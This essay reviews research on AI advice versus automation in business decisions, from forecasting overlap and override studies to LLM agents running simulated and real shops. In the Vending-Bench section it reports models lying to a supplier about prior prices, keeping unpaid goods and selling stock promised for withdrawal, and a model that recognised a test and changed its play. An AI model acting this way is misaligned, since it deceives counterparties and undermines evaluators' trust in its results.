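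Information overlap is the share of the system's information that the user already has. Amin and colleagues imagine that the user and the system each draw on a set of equally informative sources. If the system uses nine sources and the user has two of them, the overlap is 2/9. Correlation neglect means treating two opinions as independent when they are based on the same evidence. Someone who does this counts the shared sources twice.

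Suppose the retailer's expansion manager has two estimates of first-year sales in Portugal, one from a survey and one from a consultant. Each equals the true figure plus an independent error with a variance of 1. Averaging them gives an error variance of 1/2.

The manager then consults an AI system that has read only the consultant's report, so it repeats the consultant's estimate. If the manager weights opinions by their precision (1 divided by the variance) as if they were independent, the manager's own average gets a weight of 2/3 and the system's estimate gets 1/3. The consultant's figure now counts for 2/3 in total and the survey for 1/3, and the error variance is

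(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or about 0.56.

The manager would have done better without the advice, although it was no less accurate than either original source.

Now suppose the system averages nine such sources, including the manager's two. Its error variance is 1/9, or 0.11. The manager again combines the two opinions by precision, with weights of 2/11 and 9/11. Each of the manager's original sources ends up with a weight of 2/11 and each of the seven new ones with 1/11, so the variance is

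2 × (2/11)² + 7 × (1/11)² = 15/121, or about 0.12.

The table adds a system with two sources, one of which the manager already has.

| The system's sources | Manager alone | System alone | Manager with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, which the manager has | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Two, one of which the manager has | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nine, including both of the manager's | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

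The nine-source system improves the manager's estimate enormously, but accepting the system's estimate unchanged would be slightly better still.

### How advice gives way to automation

Amin and colleagues derive a general formula for this kind of user. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H that of the user's information and τ_A that of the system's. Let λ be the overlap, and let *T* be the sum of the three precisions. The expected squared error of the advised user is

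1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*².

The first term is the error there would be if the user's and the system's information really were independent. The second is the error that overlap adds, partly because the advice contains less new information and partly because the user counts the shared evidence twice. The error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the user alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the system alone.

Comparing these errors as the system improves shows three patterns. The table shows where the changes occur when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, the values Amin and colleagues use in their illustrations.

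| Overlap | Best arrangement as the system's precision rises |
|---|---|
| Low (λ = 0.45) | Advice up to about 1.55, then the system alone |
| Intermediate (λ = 0.67) | The person alone up to about 0.68, advice up to about 1.10, then the system alone |
| High (λ = 0.85) | The person alone up to 1, then the system alone |

When the overlap is below one half, even a weak system helps, because more than half of its information is new to the user. Between one half and an upper limit (0.75 here), a weak system does harm but a somewhat stronger one helps. Above that limit, advice is never the best arrangement, and the organisation should switch directly from the person to the system once the system is more precise.

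Amin and colleagues think overlap depends mainly on the field and changes little as systems improve. If a system keeps drawing at random from the same pool of sources, the share of them the user already has stays roughly constant. New kinds of data, such as those from cameras in shops, could change that share.

They conclude that automation eventually becomes the best arrangement if systems keep improving and people do not learn to use them better. The second condition is essential because a user who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse with advice than without it, nor worse than the system alone. Companies could try to train users to do this, or have the system separate what is new in its advice from what the user has already seen. They could also train systems to predict what people miss. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*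 (2025) supports this approach with an experiment in which people's decisions improved more when an AI model had more information that they lacked.

Correlation neglect is a different mistake from the one Agarwal and colleagues found. Their fact-checkers' judgements correlated only weakly with the system's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), so they had little shared evidence to count twice. The overlap is probably greater in many companies, where staff and software use the same sales reports.

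*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) adds trust to the model and shows that users who trust a system too little may avoid some of the damage from double counting. Bennouna applied his model to ChatBench, a set of records of people answering test questions with an AI assistant. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. According to his model, automation was best with GPT-4o, while the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b was at the boundary where a person advised by the AI begins to do better than either alone. Trusting GPT-4o to the right degree would have gained people about 2.6 more points, but better calibrated trust in Llama-3.1-8b would have gained them almost nothing.

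The same mechanism could mislead a board. Suppose the directors have read a consultancy's report in favour of Portugal, and the system then recommends Portugal based mostly on the same report. They may treat the recommendation as independent confirmation and commit more money. A system that drew on local planning records might be less accurate overall but more useful to them.

### When people misread a system's silence

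Calculations of the benefits of selective automation often assume that people decide the remaining cases as they would without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and chose treatments.

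Each clinician judged three patients alone and then six with an AI system. About half the clinicians saw all of its predictions. For the others, the system withheld predictions that were likely to do harm and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose what to withhold, so the sorting was far better than a real system's could be. They included some correct predictions, about 11% of those withheld, to imitate imperfect sorting.

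The results below cover only the conditions for which the system's prediction belonged to this harmful group.

| | Clinician alone | Saw the prediction | Knew the system had abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions eliminated almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. The remaining fall in overall accuracy, from 62% to 55%, could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Missing a treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unnecessary one, so counting all errors equally could understate the problem.

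The clinicians may have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient did not have pneumonia, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other conditions. The problem appeared mainly among clinicians who had not used such tools before. All the clinicians judged their unaided cases first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the difference. They were also answering an online survey rather than treating patients.

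Abstaining was still better overall than showing bad advice, so the study does not refute selective automation. But it shows that an organisation must measure accuracy on the remaining cases with people who know that the system has passed them on. Agarwal and colleagues did this, and their predictions held. In their experiment, however, the system alone decided each case where its confidence was high, whereas the clinicians in this study had to combine predictions about some of a patient's conditions with the absence of predictions about others. A buyer who sees forecasts for kettles and toasters but a blank for irons might likewise assume that irons need no attention.

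### Decisions too rare to sort

To use the rule, an organisation needs calibrated probabilities and an estimate of *V*(*x*), and it can get both only from decisions that recur and have known outcomes. The result in the example with 100 orders depends on the buyer being right in 75% of the uncertain cases and the system in 60%. After 30 such cases, the estimate of the buyer's rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, making it barely precise enough to tell the two rates apart. The retailer, with more than 1,000 orders a day, can collect 30 uncertain cases in a morning and learn the results within weeks, whereas a board that considers a new country every five or ten years would need 150 to 300 years to collect that many.

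Repetition is not always enough to show who decides better, either. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan model someone who supervises a machine through a series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor tries to make the best choice for each patient, not to find out how good the machine is. Without a biopsy, for example, nobody may learn whether the machine was right to suspect a tumour. Under some conditions, the supervisor keeps overruling the machine occasionally and never determines whether it is better. Under others, the supervisor may wrongly conclude that it is. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* points out that people may therefore keep overriding an algorithm because their situation prevents them from learning how good it is, not necessarily because they are prejudiced against machines.

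Strategic decisions have both problems. An LLM can give Portugal an 80% chance of success, but the company has no set of similar choices to check this estimate against, and it never sees the result for a country it rejects. Pooling forecasts from many companies, as Csaszar proposes, could help calibrate the system, but it would not show how well this particular board decides after seeing the system's advice, which is what *V*(*x*) measures.

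An organisation might instead divide a large decision into parts. Tan, Sagan and colleagues did this for peer review in *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), using 3,408 submissions to a machine-learning conference. They split each review into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence. LLMs scored every aspect, and the researchers used a statistical rule to choose three on which to add the human reviewers' judgements. Predictions of a paper's average score were then almost as accurate as those using human judgements on all ten.

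Human judgement adds most on aspects where it varies from paper to paper in ways the AI's scores do not reflect, and where this variation helps predict the final score. The rule therefore does not simply pick the aspects on which people and the AI disagree most. If an LLM always scores originality two points too high, for example, a formula can subtract them. The results probably look better than they would in live use, because the test was retrospective and another LLM had extracted the human judgements from published reviews.

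A board could divide its choice similarly, leaving rents and exchange rates to the system while the directors judged potential partners or the local managers. But Tan and colleagues could learn from thousands of past papers which aspects needed a person. The board has nothing comparable, so it would have to divide the work by judgement. Overlap is easier to assess than accuracy, because the directors can list what they and the system have each read without waiting to see how the shops perform.

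## Do people improve a system's operational and tactical decisions?

A company that makes thousands of routine decisions can measure whether its staff improve or worsen the results when they override the system. Researchers have done this in warehouses, shops and hiring offices. In most studies that report an average effect, overrides made the results worse, but several studies also found cases in which people had useful information that the system lacked.

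Comparing the orders that people changed with the ones they left alone can mislead. Suppose the retailer's system proposes 1,000 orders and its buyers change 100 of them. The changed orders are wrong by 30% on average and the others by 10%. The buyers may have made 100 good orders worse, or they may have picked out the 100 products that were hardest to forecast, for which the system alone would have been wrong by 40%. To find out, the retailer has to keep a record of what the system would have ordered, or use the system's figure for a random half of the orders that buyers want to change.

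### Packing, reordering and hiring

At the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, packers get instructions from software on which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. In a presentation of the study, Imdahl adds that packers switched to a larger box in about three-quarters of these cases and that packing took about 50% longer.

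If the departures caused all of that extra time, they raised the average packing time by about 3% (50% of 5.8%). The true figure is probably lower, because packers depart from the instructions more often when the items are awkward, and awkward items take longer to pack in any box.

Sun and colleagues give two reasons for the departures. Sometimes packers had more information than the software and found a better solution. A packer can see, for instance, that a coat folds smaller than its listed dimensions. In other cases, packers used a larger box to avoid a complicated arrangement, which saved them effort but cost the company more. The software was designed to fill each box as tightly as possible and didn't account for the effort this required.

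Sun and colleagues then wrote a new version of the software that predicted which packages packers would move to a larger box and adjusted its instructions to allow for this. They randomly assigned orders to the old version or the new one. Among the packages that the new version targeted, they report that switches to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The packers had as much freedom as before. The improvement came from using their past overrides as data, so even harmful overrides can be worth recording.

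Store staff also mistime orders. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on store managers' ordering, found that managers delayed ordering when the system recommended it and rushed to order when it did not. Ordering late can do as much damage as ordering the wrong quantity. The retailer sells about 27 kettles a day. If a manager orders three days after stock reaches the reorder point and the chain keeps no spare stock, it will run out three days before the delivery and miss about 80 sales.

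Managers at Amazon's warehouses have given better reasons for bypassing software that allocates staff. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, some said the software recommended cutting staff after a brief dip in packages, or pulled workers away from urgent areas. These are the managers' own accounts, with no figures on whether packages moved faster after they intervened. An Amazon planning document called for stricter enforcement of the software's plans. Alibaba's experience suggests instead finding out what the managers know and giving the software that information.

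Hiring for low-skilled service jobs is also a routine decision, and employers can use a test to do much of the sorting. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that began testing applicants but still let managers overrule the recommendations. According to an earlier version of the paper, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare locations that already used it with those that did not yet. New workers stayed about 15% longer once a location used the test.

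Hoffman and colleagues then compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from. Those who more often overruled the test hired worse people. If they had overruled it because they noticed something it could not measure, their hires should have been at least as good, so the researchers took this as evidence that many of the overrides came from bias or error.

The exceptions were not random, so differences between managers or jobs could explain part of the result. Length of stay is also an incomplete measure of a good hire, because a slow worker who stays counts as a success. Even so, the results resemble the average that Vaccaro and colleagues found in laboratory and online experiments. Managers chose better with the test than without it, and would probably have chosen even better if they had overruled it less.

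### Stocking, pricing and forecasting

Choosing which products each shop will carry is a tactical decision because it ties up money and shelf space for months, even though a company makes it one product at a time. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha report an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

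The merchants increased profit on products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it on mature and declining products. A plausible reason is that a part for a recent car model has a short sales history, while a merchant may know how many of those cars are on the road and when the part usually wears out. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales records already contain most of what the merchant knows.

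A company could therefore allow overrides only for growing products, but it may sell few of them, which would limit the gain. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a large field experiment at a chain that sells spare parts, this time with merchants changing the forecasts that go into a tool. The experiment involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products, of which only 521 (3%) were in the growth stage.

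Suppose growing products also bring in 3% of a company's profit and merchants' overrides raise the profit on them by 10%. Those overrides would add 0.3% to total profit. Ending the rest would avoid a loss of around 6%, if the merchants do as much harm as in the 2020 experiment. Most of the benefit would therefore come from stopping bad overrides.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from another company, a large retailer, similarly found that managers could improve forecasts by overriding a model when it had little historical data or when conditions were very uncertain. They made forecasts worse when they responded to pressure from others in the company or had the wrong incentives. For example, a sales manager who takes the blame for empty shelves but not for unsold stock has a reason to push every forecast up. Training that manager to forecast better would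 not help, because the manager is not trying to be accurate.

At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, algorithms set most prices, and managers monitor and can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues measured the commercial effect of these overrides in two field experiments covering about 700,000 products. Some overrides helped and others did harm, and the researchers could predict which. Companies can therefore apply the rule for selective automation to pricing. If an override's characteristics show that it will probably do harm, the company can block it or ask the manager for a reason, and let the others through.

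The tactical evidence is weaker than the operational evidence, even though it includes the clearest estimate of lost profit. That estimate comes from car parts, many of which sell steadily for years, and may not apply to seasonal fashions. The operational studies cover a wider range of work, and their outcomes, such as the time to pack a box, are easier to link to a particular decision.

The tactical studies also divide planning into thousands of choices about single products or prices, and none let a system set a total like the retailer's markdown budget. Anyone who argues for replacing people in decisions of that size still has to assume that those decisions resemble smaller ones.

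### Changing the forecast or changing the order

Someone with information the system lacks can still make its decision worse by changing the wrong number. Suppose a buyer learns that a rival chain is about to stop selling kettles and correctly expects yearly sales to rise from 10,000 to 15,000. The system cannot predict this rise from past sales. The buyer can enter the new forecast and let the system recalculate the order, or leave the forecast alone and change the order directly.

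With the new forecast, the economic order quantity rises from 500 to about 612, because it grows with the square root of demand. The reorder point also rises, because the chain would now sell about 577 kettles while waiting two weeks for a delivery, up from 385.

A buyer who changes the order directly will probably increase it by half, to 750, because demand has risen by half. That is too many, but storing the extra kettles costs little. The more expensive mistake is to leave the reorder point at 385. The chain will now sell that many in a little over nine days, so it will run out four or five days before each delivery and miss about 190 sales each time. The buyer was right about demand but did not update every number that depends on it.

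The same applies to a promotion that marketing has planned but nobody has entered in the system. Another advantage of a corrected forecast is that the company can later compare it with actual sales. If one department's corrections are nearly always too high, the company can see that someone is pushing them up.

### What staff do besides overriding

A study of overrides measures what happens when people change a system's choices, but not how the system would perform if those people left. The system depends on shop staff to count stock, report damaged goods and record late deliveries. If an assistant finds 12 kettles on a shelf where the records show 40 and corrects the records, the correction won't appear in any list of overrides, but it will improve later orders for that shop.

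The 5.77% loss at the car parts retailer comes from giving merchants the final say. It does not measure what the company would gain by dismissing them, because the same merchants may have supplied information that made the tool's recommendations good.

Staff also catch rare errors. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics*, a study of markdown pricing at a fashion retailer, describes two cases in which nobody was checking the software's prices. Algorithms that tracked competitors' prices offered a textbook for $23 million, and other software priced thousands of products at a penny, which lost many small vendors up to £100,000. A manager who glanced at the prices would have stopped either mistake. A study of ordinary weeks could miss such errors and so understate the value of having staff check prices.

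Recent tests of LLMs come closer to measuring full replacement, because in some of them nobody reviews the decisions at all.

### A supply chain run by language models

In the Beer Game, which business schools have used since the 1960s, four players run the stages of a simulated supply chain: factory, distributor, wholesaler and retailer. They place weekly orders with the stage above their own, and the factory orders its own production. Players pay for holding stock and for filling orders late. Shipments typically take two weeks to arrive, the players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

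People usually do badly in the beer distribution game, a simulation of a supply chain. Many forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received, so they order it again. A small rise in customers' purchases then causes larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with LLM agents and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students in 12 classes at Georgia Tech. Older models ran up about twice the students' costs when they ran the chain without help. Newer models that reason before answering did better than the students, with costs 33% lower for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 77% lower for Qwen-3 4B, a small Chinese model.

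With extra measures, such as sharing sales data and limiting the agents' budgets, the saving reached 80%. That figure slightly overstates the agents' advantage, because most human players in the standard game never see the sales data. The 77% saving is a fairer comparison.

In the 1990s, the evidence for EXGAME at the operational level was also that it beat students. To the objection that students are weak opponents, Long and colleagues reply that experienced supply-chain managers got similar results in this game in earlier research. But the game is famous because people do badly at it, so a large saving in the game does not imply an equally large one in a company that already orders by formula.

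The average costs conceal large differences between runs. The researchers played the 25-week game 30 times with each model, under the same conditions:

| Model, without extra measures | Average cost | Standard deviation | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 1,772 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 2,103 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 406 | 2,847 |

The reported savings imply that the average student team's cost was between 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's average cost was therefore lower than the students', but its cost in its worst run was much higher. Qwen-3 4B's cost was less than half the student average even in its worst run, so a company might reasonably accept its instability.

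Long and colleagues call the growth of this instability "agent bullwhip". Let σ²(*k*, *t*) be the variance, across repeated runs, of the order that stage *k* of the chain places in week *t*. Customers buy the same amounts in every run, so any variance comes from the agents' own decisions. Agent bullwhip occurs when

σ²(*k*, *t*) / σ²(*k* − 1, *t*) > 1,

meaning that orders vary more at one stage than at the stage below it, or when the variance at a single stage grows from week to week. If the variance doubled at each step from the retailer to the factory, the factory's orders would have eight times the variance of the retailer's. The researchers found growth in both directions. The agents did not settle down with experience, because a slightly odd order in week 3 changed the stock and the backlog that they had to deal with in week 4.

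Averaging several judgements is the usual way to reduce noise. Long and colleagues tried this by asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer, but the runs still varied substantially. They concluded that the models had no stable rule for managing stock and made systematic errors, such as overreacting to a backlog. Taking the most common answer does not correct an error that the answers share.

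Simple limits worked better. Giving each agent a fixed budget for its orders cut costs by 25% with GPT-5 mini, 41% with Llama 4 Maverick and 3% with Qwen-3 4B. The limit stopped agents that had run out of stock from placing enormous orders. A human supervisor might have done the same, but a line of code was enough. Where system-wide costs were available, training the models further on simulated supply chains improved reliability even more.

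Giving the agents more information did not always help. Telling them each week what customers had bought lowered costs for every model, by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of sales history and an analysis of how much sales varied reduced costs by 69% for the older GPT-4o mini, but the more advanced models did worse than when they received only the current sales figure. A company should therefore test whether each report it adds to an agent's instructions improves the agent's orders.

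The experiment compared agents with people but did not include agents that a person could overrule. Its results support replacing people in repeated stock decisions with clear costs, but do not show whether an experienced planner could improve on the best model by changing a few of its orders.

### A simulated vending business

Running a whole small business requires more kinds of decision. Andon Labs, a startup that studies how AI agents run businesses, tests models on this in *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, trying to make as much money as it can. It chooses products, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and even honest ones may go out of business.

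OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ranking in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much. The estimate shows how much room the models have to improve, but it does not show that an ordinary shopkeeper would do better, because it describes what good play could earn rather than what people have earned.

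A model's balance also doesn't show how it made the money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 once cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. It also reports that GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. A company whose purchasing agent did this could lose its suppliers or end up in court, and its monthly profit figures would not show the problem. A person or a second program would have to check the emails.

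Simulations may also change how a model behaves. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article from November, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it came 12th. Its suspicions were partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. A real shop has fewer staged problems, so the same model might have placed larger orders there.

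### Project Vend and other real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs have tested agents with real goods since 2025. For about a month, in the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes far below cost. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) said that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

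The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better. It used newer models and expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Few weeks now ended in a loss. Anthropic counted these compulsory checks among its most effective changes. They led to higher prices and longer promised delivery times, but both were more realistic. As with the budget limits in the Beer Game, a fixed procedure corrected errors that a person might otherwise have had to correct.

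Anthropic also tried using a second AI agent as the shop's chief executive, with power to refuse discounts. The number of discounts fell by about 80%. But the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop money too. Anthropic pointed out that the two agents ran on the same model and so shared many weaknesses. An AI supervisor like this is a poor substitute for a person with different information.

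People caught several errors that neither agent noticed. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become the shop's chief executive.

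Many of these problems arose because employees were deliberately trying to trick the agents, so ordinary customers would probably have caused fewer. But customers would also have a motive to try if they could get free goods from a shop by lying to its agent. Futurism reports that agents ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices with a starting balance of $1,000. They bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was ruined.

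Project Vend was not set up to replace people completely. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a human before buying anything. People also delivered the goods and filled the shelves. The better results of the second phase therefore came from a combination of agents, procedures and people, and Anthropic did not measure how much each contributed.

Andon Labs has since given an agent a larger shop. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card. Its founders were more interested in finding out where such an agent fails than in making a profit.

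By September, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found no other customers and little worth buying, and who wrote that the shop earned far less than the AI cost to run. If the rent came out of the same fund, five months of it, or $37,500, would explain most of the fall, and a human shopkeeper would have had to pay it too. The choice of goods seems to have been a bigger failure than the daily running of the shop. One of the founders, quoted in *When an AI agent opens a new store*, said that Luna could do each task individually but that making a profit might require something more strategic.

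The shop's daily running also depended on people. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. The clerk sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because this would have left the shop floor unattended. These refusals were overrides, though no system recorded them as overrides. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone had to remind Luna of a policy it had written itself before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

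The information a system lacks can be simple. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes a café that Andon Labs opened, where the AI agent in charge ordered 120 eggs in its first week although there was no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, the agent suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The agent also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas needed no forecasting skill to catch these mistakes, and a list of the kitchen's equipment might have prevented the egg order.

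## How well do systems handle strategic decisions, alone and as advisers?

Nobody can check a decision to open shops in Portugal as quickly as the baristas in Stockholm could see that a café without a stove did not need 120 eggs. Researchers therefore test systems on strategy with substitutes for actual decisions, mainly business games and forecasts about real ventures whose results are known within weeks.

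A substitute can leave out much of what makes a decision strategic. The retailer's directors have to settle what they want from the expansion, predict how Portuguese shoppers will respond, and commit money for years before they find out. Rivals may cut prices as soon as the shops open. LLMs have also improved so quickly that a result from 2024 may no longer hold.

### A battery company with two technologies

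In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 LLMs play Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and supercapacitors, a newer technology, bring in the rest. Each year, the player sets prices, forecasts sales, and divides a research budget between the two technologies and five kinds of improvement. The budget is capped at 3% of forecast revenue, which is never enough to fund everything.

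Around the fourth year, cheaper foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery, whatever the player does. Supercapacitors sell well only after several years of steady research. A player who ignores them can earn good profits but ends up with a shrinking company, while one who switches too early loses the profits that pay for the research. The best results usually come from protecting the old business while making modest early investments in the new one. The simulated company dismisses players who lose money three years in a row or whose sales fall far short of their forecasts.

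Allen and McDonald scored each run on total profit, revenue from supercapacitors in the final year, and all other revenue. They rescaled each measure so that the worst run in the data got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged the three. They compared the runs with the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading American university between 2018 and 2025.

A model might do well only because its training data included material about the game. When the researchers asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched published teaching materials. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its technologies and its markets, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six could give useful advice about the game under its new name.

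Most of the runs took place in August 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the average student, whereas GPT-3.5 and other early models had done much worse than the students. But GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were stronger on most other tests, fell below the student average. So did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which the researchers tested that December.

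The decline does not depend only on a model's age. The tested versions of o3 and o4-mini have the same April 2025 date, but only o4-mini, the smaller model, beat the students. General ability was also a poor guide for choosing a model. Up to a point, models that answered more graduate-level science questions correctly did better in the game, but among the most advanced models, those with higher science scores did worse.

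The stronger models made high profits but neglected supercapacitors. GPT-5 proposed pausing all research on them because of the long lead times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed keeping its limited capital for the core business. Some of these models also missed their sales forecasts and were dismissed early, which reduced their revenue. But early dismissal cannot be the main cause, because the same pattern appeared in an easier version of the game without dismissals.

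Players are not told whether to maximise profit, revenue or growth in the new technology. Maximising profit is a defensible choice, but two-thirds of the score depends on the other two measures. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on profit, 0.3 on revenue and 0 on supercapacitors, while another scores 0.5 on all three. With equal weights, the second wins by 0.5 to 0.4. If profit counts for 60% and the other measures for 20% each, the first wins by 0.6 to 0.5.

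To check whether the models had merely misunderstood what the researchers wanted, Allen and McDonald ran the game again with instructions that emphasised the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still did worse than the best small models had done with the original instructions. Those small models did much worse with the new instructions, because they spent too much on supercapacitors and were fired in the game. Misunderstanding therefore explains only part of the result, and one extra instruction can make a model that chose a good strategy choose a bad one. If the retailer's directors tell a system that they are keen on growth abroad, they may get a plan that spends too little on the shops at home.

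The students had an advantage that directors seldom have, because their course covered disruptive technologies and the balance between old and new businesses. They probably expected these issues to be central to the game. They also played at home, where the researchers could not control the conditions. The comparison shows that some models could match trained beginners in a multi-year decision in 2025, but it has little bearing on experienced executives.

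### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

The designers of a simulation decide in advance which strategies will be profitable. Earlier tests on real start-ups had a different weakness, because they measured whether LLMs agreed with experts, who could also be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) found that LLMs could evaluate business plans at a level comparable to investors. The LLMs' evaluations had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of the experts.

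In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and models to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. The projects were still raising money when the predictions were made, between 31 October and 2 November 2025. All had started after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read about them. Forecasters saw only a summary of each project, about 500 words long, which left out its name and the amount it had raised so far. The researchers filed the predictions publicly before the results came in, then compared them with the outcomes.

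Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. The more comparisons a project won, the higher the model ranked it. The researchers recruited 346 managers online, gave each three comparisons, and combined the answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while on camera and without technology.

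The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank, and *n* is the number of projects, then

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The researchers also counted how many pairs of projects each forecaster had put in the right order, and compared the money raised by the forecaster's top five projects with the money raised by the five most successful ones.

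| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the best five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Less than 50% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The 19 models' average correlation was 0.51, slightly higher than the best investor's. The average is a fairer measure of the models than the top score, since one of the 19 was likely to be lucky. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001), while its lead over the best investor is less certain (*p* = 0.063). In a second sample of 26 projects, which only the models ranked, correlations were somewhat lower and most of the same models did well.

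The managers ordered most projects hardly better than chance, yet their combined ranking found the big successes almost as well as the top models did (last column). Funds raised ranged from $10 to nearly $482,000, so an investor would care far more about the top few places than about the order of the failures. Judged by the money their top five picks raised, ordinary managers as a group gave good advice, while even the best individual investor gave only mediocre advice.

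Csaszar and colleagues then combined human and AI rankings. Gemini and the best investor together reached 0.67, which was better than the investor but worse than Gemini. A short calculation shows why. If two rankings have correlations of *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the outcome, and *c* with each other, their average has a correlation of

(*r*₁ + *r*₂)/√(2 + 2*c*)

with the outcome. With 0.74 and 0.45, this beats Gemini alone only if *c* is below about 0.29. The reported 0.67 implies that *c* was about 0.58. At that level, even the best possible weighting of the two rankings would have left the result at about 0.74, so the investor seems to have known almost nothing relevant that the model had missed.

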